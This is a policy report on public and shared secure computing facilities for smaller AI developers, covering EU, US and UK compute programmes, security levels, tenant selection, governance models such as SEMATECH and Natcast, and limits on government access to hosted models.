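No gigafactory exists yet. The competition opened in July 2026, with winners expected early in 2027 and construction later that year (CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*). In November the organisers moved the deadline for one of its two parts to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budgets (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). A small developer probably can't count on gigafactory chips before 2028.

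### The US National AI Research Resource

The American programme mostly distributes computing time that other organisations provide. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, says more than 25 companies and nonprofits have taken part since the pilot began in 2024. One of them, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised 1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, about as much as one large award in the UK.

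*NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, from the grants website Granted AI, puts the combined capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations a second). Isambard-AI's headline figure is 21 exaFLOPS, but that counts only fast, low-precision arithmetic, so the two figures may not be comparable.

In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the programme permanently. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a national website, training and user support, so the award pays for coordination rather than chips. The pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, a figure that again does not count companies separately.

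Applicants write a three-page proposal. Granted AI reports that reviewers decide on projects of up to three months within two weeks, and that they review year-long projects monthly, with decisions taking roughly six to eleven weeks. The programme mainly serves universities, nonprofits and government researchers, although some small businesses qualify and NSF plans to open more routes for them. Its emphasis on open research makes it a poor fit for a company that wants to keep its weights private.

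### How much computing an award buys

The European figures in this table come from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), by IT4I, the Czech national supercomputing centre. The fourth column shows how many chips the largest award could run continuously.

| Route | Largest award, in chip-hours | Period of use | Chips running nonstop | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | 9 | Up to 2 weeks |
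| UK open access call, 2026 | 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 160–320 | About 5 weeks from closing date to first start |
| EU Playground | 5,000 | 1–3 months | 2–7 | 2 working days |
| EU Fast Lane | 50,000 | 1–3 months | 23–68 | 4 working days |
| EU Large Scale | 2.4 million | 3–12 months | 270–1,100 | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |

These decisions are much faster than INCITE's yearly round, but most of the awards suit experiments and small models. Even if the UK gave one developer the whole of Isambard-AI for 30 days, the run would come to

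**5,448 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 3.9 million chip-hours**

The most expensive training runs of mid-2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI data that Poleg charted. At $2 per chip-hour, a $300 million run would use 150 million chip-hours, which Isambard-AI would need more than three years to supply. A $500 million run would take more than five. These estimates are rough because frontier developers use newer chips that cost more per hour but do more work.

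A month on Isambard-AI, the UK's flagship machine, could still produce a model worth stealing. At 21 exaFLOPS, it could in theory perform 5.4 × 10²⁵ calculations in 30 days. Real training runs fall well short of that, but even a third would be 1.8 × 10²⁵. The EU presumes in its 2024 AI Act that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". Isambard-AI is therefore too small for a frontier developer but large enough for the smaller developers that a secure site would serve.

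Isambard-AI could not serve many tenants at once, because one using 5,000 chips, the size assumed earlier, would fill 92 per cent of it. A secure site needs about eight tenants to break even, so it would need about 40,000 chips.

### Security beyond an ordinary research computer

Isambard-AI has better protection than a typical university machine. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Bristol team put user logins, system management, computing and security monitoring on separate networks. Users connect with short-lived certificates, and the 20 or so administrators need physical security keys. No one has a master account for every service. An outside company, NCC Group, watches for threats day and night, and people outside the Bristol team can cut off a suspicious user. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wanted the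 system to withstand sponsored hackers and corporate spies.

However, Alam and colleagues expected the machine to handle only information at the "Official" tier, the lowest of the UK government's three. In 2024 the site still only had plans for an independent assessment against the national Cyber Assessment Framework and for certification under ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. A developer should ask which of these it has since achieved. The team had not yet extended encryption to the fast network between chips or to the main file system, and it described no cap on outgoing data. It built the data centre from ready-made modules in a science park's car park, which made construction very fast, but the result is far from the shielded, windowless building in the SL5 draft.

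Work on keeping users apart is unfinished. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, tested a new way of running several users' programs on Isambard-AI. They gave one program the network identifiers of another and tried to eavesdrop, but the attempt failed because the system also checks where each request comes from. The check caused no meaningful delay. However, programs that needed the fast network had to run with broad privileges, which Watson and colleagues concede "undermines the intent of the isolation model". They called the eavesdropping test preliminary, and a state attacker would try much harder than they did.

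The same team also built an enclave for sensitive medical data, which is the part of its work most worth copying. An outside organisation sends in jobs from its own secure system and collects the results, while the machines doing the work have no direct connection to the public internet. A model developer could train in a similar enclave, provided the host added a cap on outgoing data and gave each tenant its own hardware.

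Security varies across the EU's AI compute sites. The Polish certification body PCBC (2025) has certified the supercomputing and AI services of Cyfronet, the Kraków centre that hosts one AI Factory, under ISO 27001. The certificate shows that Cyfronet manages its security risks systematically, but not that it could stop a foreign intelligence service. The published summary of the gigafactory competition lists requirements for processors, power and energy efficiency but none for security, so bidders should check the full tender documents.

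In the American programme, security depends on which provider supplies the chips, so a developer would have to assess each provider. On RAND's scale, most machines in the three programmes are probably around SL2, though Isambard-AI has some features of SL3. A developer with a model that a state wants to steal would get cheap access to chips from these programmes but little extra protection.

### Foreign-controlled applicants

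The programmes mainly check where an applicant is based. The UK requires a registration number from Companies House, the national company register, and the EU requires applicants to be established or located in a member state or an eligible partner country. Neither requirement shows who owns the company, so a foreign firm could meet either one by setting up a subsidiary. The UK also carries out due diligence on projects and on the start-ups that Sovereign AI supports, which may catch some of these cases.

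The EU is stricter about who builds its gigafactories than about who uses its AI Factories. Under its 2026 rules, it must restrict or exclude companies from outside the participating countries if their involvement would harm the EU's security or autonomy. Companies from countries with a cooperation agreement are normally exempt. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, wants the EU to reject any consortium controlled by a large non-European cloud provider. Its members may compete with those providers, so it may have a commercial interest in the rule. But the concern is reasonable, since whoever runs a site has daily physical access to it.

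A secure site should check who owns or can influence its tenants. It could ask each applicant to name its large shareholders, major lenders and board members, and anyone else who can demand access to its technology. The contract should require the tenant to report any change, because a start-up may take foreign money after it is admitted. The host needs to judge control case by case, because a blanket ban on foreign investors would exclude many good start-ups and would not stop a spy on a tenant's staff.

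### The European case for sovereignty

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, calls access to gigafactory-scale computing a "strategic necessity" in W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. The argument is that developers who rent all their chips from American companies depend on those companies and on the US government, either of which could raise prices, change terms or cut off access.

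Some customers also cannot accept foreign-built AI. The British start-up Cosine, which Sovereign AI supports, builds models for such clients in defence and national security, according to Computer Weekly. Companies like Cosine have a strong reason to want a host in their own country.

European sovereignty over the AI gigafactories is limited because the most important hardware is American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure the gigafactories can get chips. Europe would control the buildings, the operators and the law that applies to them, but not the supply of processors. That may be enough to protect model weights, because a thief is more likely to come through the staff or the network than through the chip maker, but it does not guarantee access to future chips.

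Critics also say the effort is too small and too late. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* reported concerns that American companies were already investing in larger sites, and the figures support them. If seven gigafactories share €30 billion, each gets about €4.3 billion, which would buy roughly an eighth of a gigawatt at the $38 billion per gigawatt used earlier. In late 2026 Anthropic alone was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, more than the whole programme.

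This criticism is decisive if the aim is to catch up with the American leaders, but it matters much less for a developer that needs 5,000 chips, which would fit comfortably in a gigafactory.

A lack of customers may be the more serious problem. Private investors are to provide about two-thirds of the money, and they will have to sell whatever capacity the public buyers don't take. Long queues for today's public machines are weak evidence that they can sell it, because most people in those queues pay nothing. A developer that has to pay will compare prices with the American clouds, which buy chips in far larger numbers. Strong security might let European sites offer something the ordinary clouds don't, but only if they build it in from the start.

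### Choosing among applicants

Operators of a secure site should first check whether an applicant needs secrecy. This wasn't a scored criterion in the UK's large calls for compute applications. Sovereign AI judged companies on their strategic relevance, growth plans, technical quality and need for compute. The criteria for the open access call were scientific ambition, past use of AI chips and research ethics. These are sensible criteria for allocating chips, but they don't screen out companies that intend to publish their model weights.

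Applicants who only need chips can get them elsewhere. The UK's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small companies up to £400,000 each to spend with commercial cloud providers. At $1.30 to the pound, £400,000 would buy roughly 170,000 to 350,000 chip-hours. The whole scheme would cost the government at most £8 million and would not require building anything.

The host needs to know what a thief could do with each remaining applicant's finished model and how soon the model's weights would move to an ordinary cloud.

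Merit is harder to judge when the details are secret. In the open access call, applicants reviewed up to five of one another's proposals. Reviewers did not score proposals from the same group as their own, so they could not improve their chances by marking down a rival. This peer scoring is fair and saves the cost of outside experts, but it lets possible competitors see a company's plans, as INCITE's peer review can. The vetted reviewers suggested earlier would need to decide only whether the team can complete the run and whether the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Scientific novelty matters less because the purpose is protection.

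**Size limits** keep large companies from taking capacity meant for small ones, but the usual definitions fit AI developers badly. The European Commission's 2003 definition covers companies with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million. It would admit a start-up with 200 employees, little revenue and a billion euros from investors, but exclude a modest software company with 300 staff. Annual spending on compute is a better test for a secure site, because it shows whether the developer could pay for SL4 itself.

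**A safety record** is the least developed criterion. Young companies have short records, and a company with no reported incidents may not have noticed any. If the host rejects applicants for past breaches, companies will stop admitting to them. It is fairer to ask how an applicant found and handled its last security problem, then test its offices and accounts with simulated attacks before admission. The host could also make continued access conditional on tenants testing their models for dangerous abilities. How many applicants to admit also depends on whether more developers would speed up the AI race, which a later section discusses.

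### Thin allocations, capture and idle machines

Public programmes tend to give small awards to many applicants because awards please recipients and refusals have to be explained. One UKRI call divided 2 million chip-hours into awards of 50,000 to 150,000, enough for 13 to 40 projects. The largest award would keep 34 chips busy for six months. Another UKRI call set aside 8 million chip-hours with a minimum award of 200,000, which limits the number of teams but gives each enough compute to train something substantial.

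Spreading compute thinly across many tenants would be worse at a secure site, because admitting each tenant costs money. If joining costs $20 million a year, a developer that received 1 million chip-hours would spend roughly 7 to 13 times the market value of those chip-hours to join. The host should therefore set a high minimum award and accept that it will turn most applicants away. The median award, expressed as the number of chips it would keep running nonstop, is a simple measure of whether the host has kept to that policy.

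Capture means that well-connected companies win more than their merits justify. None of the three programmes has published evidence that would settle whether this happens, but some of their rules make it easier. In the EU, companies that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council go to the front of the queue without further evaluation. In the UK, Sovereign AI owns shares in some start-ups and also awards computing time, so it could favour the companies it has invested in. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the unit was in talks with about 30 companies over access. Such talks can help officials understand what companies need, but companies left out may hear about opportunities late. Repeated wins by the same companies would not prove capture, because earlier winners may simply be better.

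The UK has tried lotteries as a partial remedy. In the open access call, reviewers sorted proposals into three tiers, and the organisers could draw lots among those that had passed a quality threshold. The cloud call allowed for a ballot if too many good companies applied. A lottery doesn't favour insiders, and it is an honest way to choose when reviewers can't really distinguish between proposals. Lotteries would suit a secure site less well, because there may be only a handful of eligible developers and the differences between them could matter a great deal. The officials who choose tenants for a secure site should have no financial stake in them, and the host should publish the share of chip-hours that goes to repeat winners.

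Idle machines are expensive because most of the cost comes before the first job. If Isambard-AI costs £300 million over five or six years, each chip-hour costs about £1.05 to £1.26 when every chip is always busy. At 60 per cent use, the cost rises to between £1.75 and £2.10. The UK guards against this in several ways:

- Under the *AIRR Innovator route*, applicants new to the system get their full award only after a first month in which they show that their software works at scale.
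- Rapid Access hours expire after three months, and winners can't postpone the start.
- A company that has used more than 90 per cent of its hours can ask for half as much again.

These rules work well for small projects, but a large training run is more likely to leave chips idle. If a tenant reserves 5,000 chips and its code is a week late, it wastes 840,000 chip-hours, worth about $1.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. An ordinary research centre would lend the chips to someone else for the week, but a secure site can't easily do that because it would have to wipe the machines and let another organisation's code into the tenant's racks.

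A secure host could require every tenant to complete a short trial run on a few hundred chips before setting a date for the main run. It could also keep a list of the tenant's smaller jobs, such as safety tests of earlier models, to run whenever the main job stops. The UK government reserves the right to interrupt open access projects for urgent national needs. A secure host that wants the same right should use it only between training runs, or its tenants will have to plan for a loss they can't predict.

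## Choosing who owns, pays for and governs the facility

A shared secure site takes years to build and may serve tenants for many more, so it will probably outlast the government that approves it. Its owner, funders and board will determine how it treats small tenants and whether it survives a change of president. There are four main ways to arrange ownership, funding and governance.

| Arrangement | Owner | Who pays | Who decides | Nearest example |
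|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned, contractor-operated | The state | Taxpayers, plus users' fees | A department, through its contract with the operator | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Industry consortium with public money | Usually the consortium | Members and the state | A board of member companies | SEMATECH |
| New nonprofit | The nonprofit or its partners | Mostly taxpayers at first | Trustees, subject to a department's approval | Natcast |
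| Private site with conditions | A company | The company, with public help on permits and power | The company, within its security commitments | Special compute zones, so far only a proposal |

### SEMATECH, an industry consortium with public money

During the 1980s, American chip makers lost much of their market to Japanese rivals, and the Pentagon worried about relying on foreign chips. In August 1987 a group of American companies formed SEMATECH (semiconductor manufacturing technology) to improve how they made chips. Its 14 members included Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). Congress authorised up to $100 million a year in matching funds, which gave the consortium an annual budget of about $200 million.

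SEMATECH's member companies were in charge of it. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), they chose the research, supplied about 60 per cent of the technical staff and paid at least half the cost. DARPA, which oversaw the grants for the Pentagon, attended board meetings as a non-member, and Congress limited the Pentagon's power to change the research programme. But before DARPA provided funding in May 1988, it used its control of the money to get SEMATECH to promise to produce a detailed operating plan and to spend at least 20 per cent of the budget on outside research.

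SEMATECH began by building a complete production line. In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH moved much of its money into helping those suppliers, and by 1992 it was using only about 60 per cent of its own factory's capacity. GAO thought studying the suppliers carefully at the outset might have led to a cheaper building. An AI host could make the same mistake by ordering 40,000 chips before it knows how many developers will sign contracts.

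SEMATECH also lost some members because of the change of direction. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that the consortium had strayed from developing manufacturing processes and was giving cash to equipment companies instead.

Such departures would do more harm to a shared AI site. If three of its eight tenants left, the site would cost $500 million a year on the earlier assumptions and replace only $350 million of private spending. SEMATECH required two years' notice, which gave it time to adjust. Two years is a long commitment for a start-up, so a host might ask for one year's notice and keep a cash reserve.

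The government first committed to funding SEMATECH for five years, then renewed the funding. In 1992 GAO pointed out that nobody had set criteria for ending it, and listed reducing the government's share every year as one option. SEMATECH announced in 1994 that it would give up the subsidy, and federal funding ended in fiscal year 1996, according to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003). The members then paid more than before, which is the best evidence that they found the consortium worthwhile.

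They also began to admit foreign companies. In 1988 SEMATECH had turned away the American arm of a Japanese chip maker (Hitachi according to Irwin and Klenow, NEC according to Flamm and Wang). By 2003, five of its 13 members were foreign. This route to independence would be harder for a secure AI site, because every foreign member would raise a security question.

### The dispute over what SEMATECH achieved

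American chip makers recovered in the years after SEMATECH began, and some people gave it part of the credit. One member company called it "a key ingredient in the resurgence". Clark McFadden, who introduced a panel discussion in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, said SEMATECH had met its technology goals and continued to attract growing investment from its members.

Irwin and Klenow thought other changes might explain most of the recovery. Over the same period, the dollar fell sharply, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and memory chips became less important than microprocessors. In 1992, GAO expected SEMATECH to bring American equipment level with Japan's by the end of the year, short of the original aim of world leadership. It also expected Japanese factories to keep making chips more cheaply.

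Irwin and Klenow also tried to measure how membership changed companies' research spending. They compared that spending as a share of sales at 71 companies, six of them SEMATECH members, and adjusted for the company, its age and the year. Members' research spending was lower than it otherwise would have been by about 1.4 per cent of sales. That came to about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's research spending.

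They concluded that members were saving money by sharing research that each would otherwise have duplicated. They argued that companies have every reason to do this without help, so such savings don't justify a public subsidy.

Flamm and Wang found serious errors in this work. Irwin and Klenow had mislabeled two sets of results and reported one estimate as far larger than it was. Some of the 71 companies didn't make chips. With the errors corrected and more data added, the estimates still suggested that SEMATECH had reduced members' research spending somewhat, but they were too uncertain to show by how much.

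Flamm and Wang also rejected the argument about subsidies. When two companies split the cost of preliminary research, later projects that were too expensive may become worth doing. Sharing can therefore increase research, and the public can benefit more than the companies do.

The case for public money is stronger for a security programme than it was for SEMATECH, because much of the harm from stolen weights falls on people outside the company. The programme would also aim to reduce tenants' spending on duplicated guards and test teams. But if tenants also spent less on monitoring their own staff and offices, the facility would have made them easier to steal from. A host should ask tenants each year how much they spend on the security they still handle themselves.

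### How dues can restore the advantage of size

SEMATECH charged each member 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow). According to Flamm and Wang, the maximum was set at 15 per cent of the members' combined $100 million contribution.

Natcast's *Membership Pricing* (2024) is a useful comparison. Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run a national chip research centre, charged fixed fees based on company size. The table uses its full price for chip companies, planned for 2027 after two years of discounts, and does not adjust for inflation.

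| Chip sales | SEMATECH dues | Share of sales | Natcast fee | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5% | $50,000 | 0.25% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% | $150,000 | 0.15% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% | $500,000 | 0.03% |
| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3% | $1 million | 0.02% |

SEMATECH's minimum fee raised the rate for the company with $20 million in sales from 1 to 5 per cent, while its maximum reduced the rate for the company with $5 billion to 0.3 per cent. The smaller company therefore paid nearly 17 times as large a share of its sales. Natcast's scale still charged the smaller company more than 12 times as large a share, but the difference mattered less because the fees were so low. Natcast could keep them low because the government had agreed to pay almost all its costs.

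SEMATECH's minimum contribution of $1 million a year kept companies out. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers that hadn't joined, and most said the main reason was that they were too small to afford it. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor also cited the burden of sending their best engineers to SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, for a year or more. The members had about 220 people there, an average of 16 each. Sending 16 people would take 8 per cent of the workforce of a developer with 200 employees.

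GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership that would give small companies access to parts of the programme. Four of the ten executives said they would benefit most from information, including seminars and technical papers. But the head of a research firm warned that companies won't pay dues if outsiders get the same benefits free. A secure building has less of this problem because its host can refuse to admit developers that haven't paid. Shared research on security equipment is harder to limit to those who pay, so the public should expect to cover a larger share of its cost.

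Suppose the host of a shared site charged every tenant a flat $20 million a year on top of the $20 million that joining already costs. In the earlier worked example, security would then take 40 per cent of the smallest developer's budget instead of 30, and hosting would narrow that developer's gap with the largest by 30 per cent instead of 50.

A fee of 2 per cent of annual spending would leave the gap unchanged, because everyone would pay the same rate. The smallest developer would pay $4 million and one that spends $2 billion would pay $40 million. But a tenant in this example saves only $50 million a year after joining costs and before the fee, so any developer that spends more than $2.5 billion would lose money by joining. A maximum fee is therefore easier to defend than a minimum one, because it keeps larger tenants who help to cover the fixed cost.

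If eight tenants each spent $500 million, fees of this kind would cover only $80 million of a $560 million security bill. If industry paid at least half, as GAO advises, each tenant would owe at least $35 million, which is 17.5 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends $200 million. SEMATECH's members could pay half because they included some of the largest companies in the industry. A site for small developers needs a government willing to pay most of its costs for as long as it operates.

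Natcast based its fees on the sales of a member's ultimate parent company, so a large group could not join cheaply through a subsidiary. A host should copy that rule but use compute spending instead of sales, as in the size test suggested for admission. It should also keep votes separate from fees. Irwin and Klenow report that SEMATECH's larger members reputedly had more say over its research, and a small developer would have little reason to trust a board controlled by its biggest rivals.

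Even a successful consortium may lose members when money is short. Semiconductor Digest reported that Samsung and LG stayed out of SEMATECH's international successor because of financial trouble. The dues were secret, but the budget averaged about $5 million for each of the 15 members.

### Natcast and the weakness of a long contract

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told the US Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center as a "public private-sector consortium". The department decided that a new, independent nonprofit should run it. It invited nominations for a committee to choose the first trustees, who set up the nonprofit, Natcast, in 2023. On 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump's inauguration, the department signed an agreement to pay Natcast more than $7.4 billion to run the centre for ten years.

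Natcast's founders meant it to last for decades. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) draws on interviews with five people who had served on its board or overseen it from inside the government. Some said the Belgian research centre imec had inspired it. Imec was funded entirely by government when it started in 1984, but by 2024 it received 75 per cent of its budget from industry. To protect Natcast in the meantime, its agreement required the department to pay it every year and whenever it reached certain milestones, and allowed termination only for particular reasons.

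The new commerce secretary, Lutnick (2025), declared the agreement void on 25 August. Under the Government Corporation Control Act, an agency may establish a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically authorises it. Lutnick argued that the CHIPS Act gave no such authority and that the department had in effect created Natcast itself. The department had written a 250-page guidebook for the trustees, and Natcast's bylaws were nearly identical to the draft in the guidebook. Lutnick also objected that the limits on termination would constrain future administrations.

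The Justice Department agreed in a published opinion. It acknowledged that it had informally told the previous administration the plan was lawful, but called its earlier reasoning flawed.

The Department of Commerce announced that NIST would take over running the centre. By November 2025 Natcast had laid off most of its staff, and the three research sites it had planned were not going ahead. One, in Albany, New York, was to have received up to $825 million initially. NIST was instead inviting companies to propose projects of at least $10 million and encouraging them to offer taxpayers a financial return. A former Commerce official told Zhang that many people in industry would probably not engage again after years of work that came to nothing.

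The clauses that were supposed to protect Natcast became part of the case against it. A law that explicitly authorised the nonprofit would have removed Lutnick's legal argument, and anyone who wants to set up an American host of this kind should get such a law passed first. But a law might not have been enough to save Natcast. Zhang's sources said major delays began as soon as the new administration took office, because the department's leaders withheld approvals for research, awards and buildings. The department could veto any of Natcast's programmes, so it could stop the organisation without going to court.

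SEMATECH had better protection. The companies formed it themselves, and Congress then authorised the grants by law. Federal money continued under Presidents Reagan, Bush and Clinton. The members were also large employers that paid half the cost, so they had the means and a reason to defend it. Small AI developers would have much less influence in Washington.

The collapse of a host would do more damage than Natcast's did, because the host would be holding its tenants' models. Lutnick wrote to Natcast that any further work was at its own risk. If guards and technicians at a secure site received a similar letter, the tenants would need time to get their weights out. The host should therefore have a closing-down reserve that no later official can redirect. Six months of security for eight tenants would cost $280 million. State ownership of the building and chips would also let the site survive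 its operator's collapse.

### Special compute zones

The Institute for Progress would leave ownership with the companies. It proposes special compute zones where the government would give them faster permits and easier financing in return for security commitments. Companies could quickly build very large data centres there, each drawing at least five gigawatts. Suitable places include federal land, existing nuclear sites and coal plants about to close.

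The companies would benefit mainly by saving time. IFP estimates that electricity adds only about 5 per cent to the yearly cost of the chips and the data centre around them, so cheaper power alone wouldn't persuade anyone to accept stricter security. But new transmission lines take ten years on average to build. The earlier estimate put the cost of a one-year delay at $543 million for a 100-megawatt data centre. If that cost scales with size, a one-year delay at five gigawatts would cost about $27 billion, far more than any of the security budgets considered so far.

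This gives the government a strong bargaining position with the largest companies, but a smaller developer has little use for the offer. At 2 kilowatts per chip, a developer with 5,000 chips needs 10 megawatts, or 0.2 per cent of a zone. Zones would probably make the leading developers safer and help them pull further ahead. The government could reduce this added advantage by requiring each zone to reserve some capacity for smaller tenants. Eight tenants with 5,000 chips each would need about 80 megawatts, or 1.6 per cent of a zone. The zone would then need the same separation between its hosting staff and its model developers as a commercial cloud does.

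The government could also attach too many conditions to the bargain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an order that offered federal land for AI data centres and required some security in return. IFP thought the security requirements were too weak, and it also criticised a rule that the sites use only clean energy, because gas plants would have to supply much of the power in the near term. Each added condition makes the offer less attractive, and a company that can build elsewhere may reject the whole offer, including the security rules.

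The government's bargaining power is greatest before construction. Once a company has its permits and power plant, officials will find it hard to punish a security lapse without shutting down an expensive data centre. Public loans could help, since power projects usually take longer to pay for themselves than a data centre lasts, according to IFP. The lender could set a lower interest rate for each year the site passes a theft test.

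A privately owned site would probably survive a change of government because it doesn't depend on an annual budget, but its security conditions might not. IFP's plan relies on executive action, which a later president can reverse, and a company under pressure to expand will ask for exemptions. The government should publish how many exemptions it grants each year, even if the details are secret.

### The case for public AI and the case for contractors

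Some advocates want the state to do much more than host private developers. In 2024 Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, proposed that the US government build its own data centres, train its own models on them and hire the people to do it. This public system would exist alongside private companies, which would be regulated somewhat like utilities. They considered the National AI Research Resource too small, and not really public because it depends on private providers.

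They mainly object that the government hands too much of its technical work to contractors. They argue that contractors charge high prices for work of uneven quality and leave officials without the skills to judge it, and they cite the failed launch of the Affordable Care Act website. They think a committed public workforce would be cheaper and would also make the government a better customer.

Lockwood rejected most of this in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood worked on government supercomputers for a contractor before moving to the AI industry, and thinks hiring is the biggest obstacle. An AI expert on a competitive salary would earn more than the president, and money alone would not make up for slow decisions and colleagues who cannot be fired. Lockwood also argues that the national laboratories have succeeded for decades with contractors such as UT-Battelle, which runs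 Oak Ridge.

The difficulty of hiring is a very strong argument against a government trying to compete with OpenAI, but a weaker one against a government hosting other developers. A secure site needs guards, engineers who can keep AI chips running and specialists in defending against state hackers. It doesn't need people who can design a frontier model, because its tenants bring their own. Still, a contractor can usually pay more than the civil service for scarce engineers with security clearances.

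Lockwood is less convincing on security. He claims that the companies training frontier models protect them at least as well as classified data centres protect secrets, but the security reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. His challenge to show that the government does better is still fair, given the national laboratories' record of intrusions. Public ownership makes a site secure only if the owner pays for the right building, rules and staff.

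The critique's most practical warning is that parts of the government stop work when Congress fails to pass a budget. Lockwood's salary continued during such a lapse only because a contractor was paying it. If 40,000 chips stood idle, the site would waste nearly $2 million a day at $2 per chip-hour. Its guards would still have to work, and its tenants would fall behind their competitors. A host should have funding that lasts several years and, if the law allows, the right to keep its fees and spend them during a lapse.

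For small developers, government ownership with a contractor as operator is probably the best of the four arrangements. The laboratories already have the legal authority, the land and decades of practice in replacing operators without closing sites, all of which a new nonprofit would lack. Department ownership also keeps the tenants' rivals from controlling the building.

Its main weakness is that officials may run the site for their own purposes, since a department that pays most of the bills has little need to please its tenants. Congress could require a board on which tenants hold some of the seats, with one vote each regardless of how much they pay, and could require the department to explain publicly whenever it overrules the board. A consortium modeled on SEMATECH could work alongside the site on equipment every developer needs, such as the sealed module for weights. Large companies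 could pay most of the consortium's dues, and small ones could join as associates.

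## Limiting government access to tenants' models and data

A government that owns a secure site, pays most of its costs and appoints its operator can access whatever tenants keep there, and it may want to. Intelligence agencies use advanced models, regulators want to know what new models can do, and some officials may feel that public funding entitles them to the results. A developer that moves in to protect its model from a foreign intelligence service therefore has to consider what its own government might do with the model.

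### Six routes to a tenant's model

| Route | What it could look like at a shared site | Can the state use it on a developer that isn't a tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical control | Guards let officials into a tenant's room, or a technician copies a disk | Only by searching or seizing the building |
| Administrator access | The host's staff read backups, logs or the memory of a running server | Only if the government runs the developer's servers |
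| Contract terms | A clause lets agencies use, share or keep the tenant's data | Only if the developer signs a government contract |
| Intelligence law | A secret order makes the operator hand over data and keep quiet | Yes, through the developer or its cloud provider |
| Emergency powers | Officials order the tenant to supply its model, or take over the chips | Yes |
| Pressure through permits or procurement | An official hints that a renewed tenancy or a federal contract depends on cooperation | Yes, but a tenant has more to lose |

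Hosting makes most of these routes harder for tenants to notice. An official who wants data from a company's own office usually has to go to the company, whose lawyers can object before it hands anything over. At a shared site, an order to the operator might be enough, and the tenant might never learn of it.

The host needs much of its access to look for intruders, replace broken servers and check code for anything harmful, but the same access would let it copy a tenant's model. The host's staff should therefore have only the access they need to protect the tenant, and the tenant should be able to find out if they use it for anything else.

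### What US policy asks of developers

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave NIST, a US government agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It calls for a broader voluntary scheme:

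1. Agencies develop a secret test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order requires agencies to protect developers' secrets, including from the agencies' own insiders, and bars anyone from using it to create compulsory licences. But it gives no one the right to enforce it in court, so a developer that wants to hold an agency to those promises needs them in a contract too. Executive orders can also be short-lived. In January 2025, Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had set some similar tasks.

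Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published it as of 13 October, and calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who could read it, or whether a participant could also share its model with a foreign government. A large laboratory can ask its contacts in Washington, but a small developer may have to choose where to train without knowing the rules.

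NSA wants to go further than the order. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. According to the article, "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government machines, or receiving it for security tests on classified networks. If NSA uses the company's service, the weights stay with the developer.

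NSA also has uses for the models. Defense One cites *New York Times* reporting that NSA was testing Anthropic's Mythos on the defences of US military networks and on weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The June memorandum NSPM-11 directs agencies to help protect AI developers, and it also directs the national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models. A department that hosts developers could therefore face pressure to obtain their models for government use.

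### Senator Warner's bill

US Senator Mark Warner's bill S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would make access compulsory. It would require a developer to give NSA a covered model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. If a developer failed to do so, the attorney general would have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access before it faced a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

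The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that NSA could not block a release or order changes to a model. The bill also doesn't specify what happens if NSA hasn't finished its tests after 21 days. The firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. The bill would also need redrafting because it tells NSA to build its testing facility with resources from the Biden order that Trump rescinded.

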